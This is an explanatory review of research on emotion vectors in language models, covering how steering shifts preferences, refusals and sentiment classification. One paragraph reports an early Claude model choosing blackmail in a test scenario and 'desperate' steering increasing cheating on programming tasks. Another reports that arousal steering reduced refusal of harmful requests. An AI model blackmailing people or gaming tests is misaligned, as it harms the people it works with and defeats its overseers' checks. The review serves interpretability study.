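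Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered with emotion vectors, but only on the words describing some of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Claude answered with a single token, A or B, so the vectors could not have worked by adding emotional words to its reply. They could still have changed how Claude processed the description, making an unpleasant task resemble a pleasant one.

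The vectors also affect behaviour over longer stretches. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time in a test scenario. Steering towards "desperate" increased the rate and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that reducing activation along "nervous" also increased blackmail. "Nervous" and "desperate" are both unpleasant and agitated, yet steering towards them had opposite effects on blackmail. An emotion's position on the circumplex is therefore not enough to predict the effect of steering with its vector.

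### Steering through words

An emotion vector affects the model's vocabulary directly, because an unembedding matrix at the end of the network converts the activation into a score for every possible next token. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" vector raises the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raises those of "grief" and "tears". A steered model may write an urgent sentence first and then continue in keeping with it. Some evidence suggests that steering can change behaviour without emotional vocabulary, because "desperate" steering increased cheating on programming tasks even in some cases where the text looked composed.

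*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a fitted arousal axis made it refuse harmful requests less often, and steering the other way made it refuse more often. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary words that start a refusal or an answer, an explanation they call lexical mediation. Of the model's refusals, 83.4% begin with "I", usually in "I can't", compared with 4.6% of its compliant replies, which more often start with "Here" or "Yes". On this account, if steering shifts the scores the model gives these words, the rest of the reply changes too.

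To test this, Sun and colleagues picked 21 such tokens and held their scores at the values recorded for the first position in the reply. They did the same with 21 random tokens as a control.

| Condition | No tokens held | 21 random tokens held | 21 refusal and compliance tokens held |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.5% refused | 86.5% | 26.0% |
| Arousal lowered slightly | 90.0% refused | 90.0% | 44.0% |

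The words clearly matter for refusal. Sun and colleagues conclude that the steering effect collapses when they hold the tokens fixed, but in their figures it grows. Steering adds 3.5 percentage points with no tokens held and 18 with the 21 tokens held. With no tokens held, the refusal rate is already close to its ceiling before steering, which limits the first increase, but the difference remains in log-odds (0.34 compared with 0.80). If they recorded the held scores while steering, those scores could themselves contain the steering effect. A cleaner test would steer the model while holding the tokens at their unsteered scores.

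The positions of these words also fit the account imperfectly. On the fitted axes, refusal tokens average −0.011 for valence and −0.007 for arousal, while compliance tokens average 0.012 and about zero. The gap is about three times as large for valence, so if steering acted directly on the words, valence should be the more effective axis, but in the experiments arousal gave more consistent control. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that steering may also work through routes they did not measure. Their evidence supports a direct effect on words as one route, and most of the words involved are not emotional.

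Scherbakov and colleagues found a similar partial role for vocabulary in Qwen3-8B. For 20 concept pairs, they counted how often the model's replies used the words most typical of the target concept's stories. These words made up 1.87% of unsteered replies and 3.99% of strongly steered ones. Across the pairs, though, the increase correlated at only 0.36 with a judge model's assessment of how well the steering worked.

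Scherbakov and colleagues also replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side of ten pairs with neutral nouns such as "thing" and recalculated the vectors. Eight kept a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, and the lowest was 0.78. They take this as evidence that the vectors capture concepts and not just characteristic words. The test rules out dependence on a few words, but stories that differ in hundreds of words would keep many other lexical cues. Rebuilding static vectors from the same altered stories would show whether static vectors are just as stable.

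### Removing eight emotions from two small models

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan and colleagues tested whether two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, need their emotion directions to classify sentiment. The eight emotion vectors sum to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. The researchers removed this space from the activations and asked the models whether tweets were positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger, compared with 0.78 and 0.46 when they removed random seven-dimensional spaces.

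The comparison with a random space favours the emotion space, because activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. In the smaller model, removing the emotion space changed 4.66% of the squared length of the activations, compared with only 0.77% for a random space. For a fairer test, Khan and colleagues removed only part of the emotion component from each text, so that the size of the change matched the random removal. The squared size of the change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so the fraction was typically about √(0.77/4.66), or two-fifths, in the smaller model and about a fifth in the larger one.

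| Dataset and model | Accuracy, nothing removed | Accuracy, random removal | Accuracy, emotion removal | Extra loss, in points | Adjusted p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, 0.5B | 87.17% | 86.39% | 84.00% | 2.39 | 0.002 |
| Tweets, 3B | 87.50% | 87.04% | 85.94% | 1.10 | 0.042 |
| Film reviews, 0.5B | 90.00% | 89.81% | 89.15% | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Film reviews, 3B | 81.67% | 81.70% | 81.14% | 0.57 | 0.11 |

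The p values use the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers run several tests, here eight. The other four tests used emotion vectors cleaned with neutral text and gave the same pattern, with significant losses on tweets and none on film reviews. Each test set has 600 texts, so the extra losses on tweets amount to about 14 and 7 tweets. The larger model's result is fragile because a second correction for the eight tests gives an interval that includes zero. Khan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory, partly because they had already inspected the tweets.

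A larger problem is that the emotion space contains much of the sentiment direction, which runs from the average negative text to the average positive one. For tweets, 59% of the direction's squared length lies in the emotion space in the smaller model and 57% in the larger, compared with under 1% expected for a random space. Removing the emotion space therefore removes a good deal of the positive-versus-negative information that the task requires, so Khan and colleagues do not claim a specifically emotional mechanism. A test for one would keep the sentiment direction intact, remove the rest of the emotion space, and use a task that requires telling apart emotions of the same valence, such as fear and anger.

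Steering results from the same models show that the cleaning step can matter a lot. For tweets, cleaning raised the cosine between the valence direction and the sentiment direction from 0.08 to 0.72 in the smaller model and from 0.17 to 0.66 in the larger. Steering with the cleaned direction shifted the models' preference for "positive" over "negative" more than any of 50 random directions did, but steering with the uncleaned direction did not.

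### What bears on the geometry

Most of these tests concern a single direction. The graded doses show that the score on "afraid" depends on context, but they would give the same result if the other 170 emotions were not arranged in any orderly way. Measuring all 171 vectors on the same prompts would add little, because nearly parallel vectors have similar scores on any text, as with Hollowell's scores on other documents.

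Ablating a whole space also can't show how the emotions are arranged within it, because the result depends only on which dimensions the emotion vectors span. The loss would be the same if fear and joy swapped places. The Elo results are compatible with Claude's preferences depending on a single direction p. In that case, the effect of steering with each emotion vector v(e) would be roughly proportional to p · v(e), however the emotions were arranged at right angles to p.

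Steering along the fitted axes comes closest to testing the plane itself, because Sun and colleagues did this in twelve directions around it. On a scale from 1 to 5, steering towards positive valence raised the valence of the generated text by 0.75, and steering towards negative valence lowered it by 0.73. Steering towards high arousal raised arousal by 0.50 and hardly affected valence. However, steering towards positive valence raised arousal almost as much, by 0.49, and steering towards negative valence raised it by 0.22. The two axes are therefore only partly independent in the output, and because arousal rose in both valence directions, the pattern resembles the V in human ratings more than an even circle. These effects are from the greatest steering strength, at which the model often produced abnormal text in the refusal tests.

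Near-identical texts could test the geometry of the emotion vectors if researchers used them to build the vectors as well as check them. For each emotion, they would average the difference in activation between the two texts in many minimal pairs, such as prompts that differ only in whether a dose is safe or dangerous, and then compute the principal components of these averages. The same analysis of fixed word vectors should show almost no structure, provided that the same replaced words appear equally often for every emotion. If valence and arousal were still the leading axes in the model's activations, word frequencies could not explain them.
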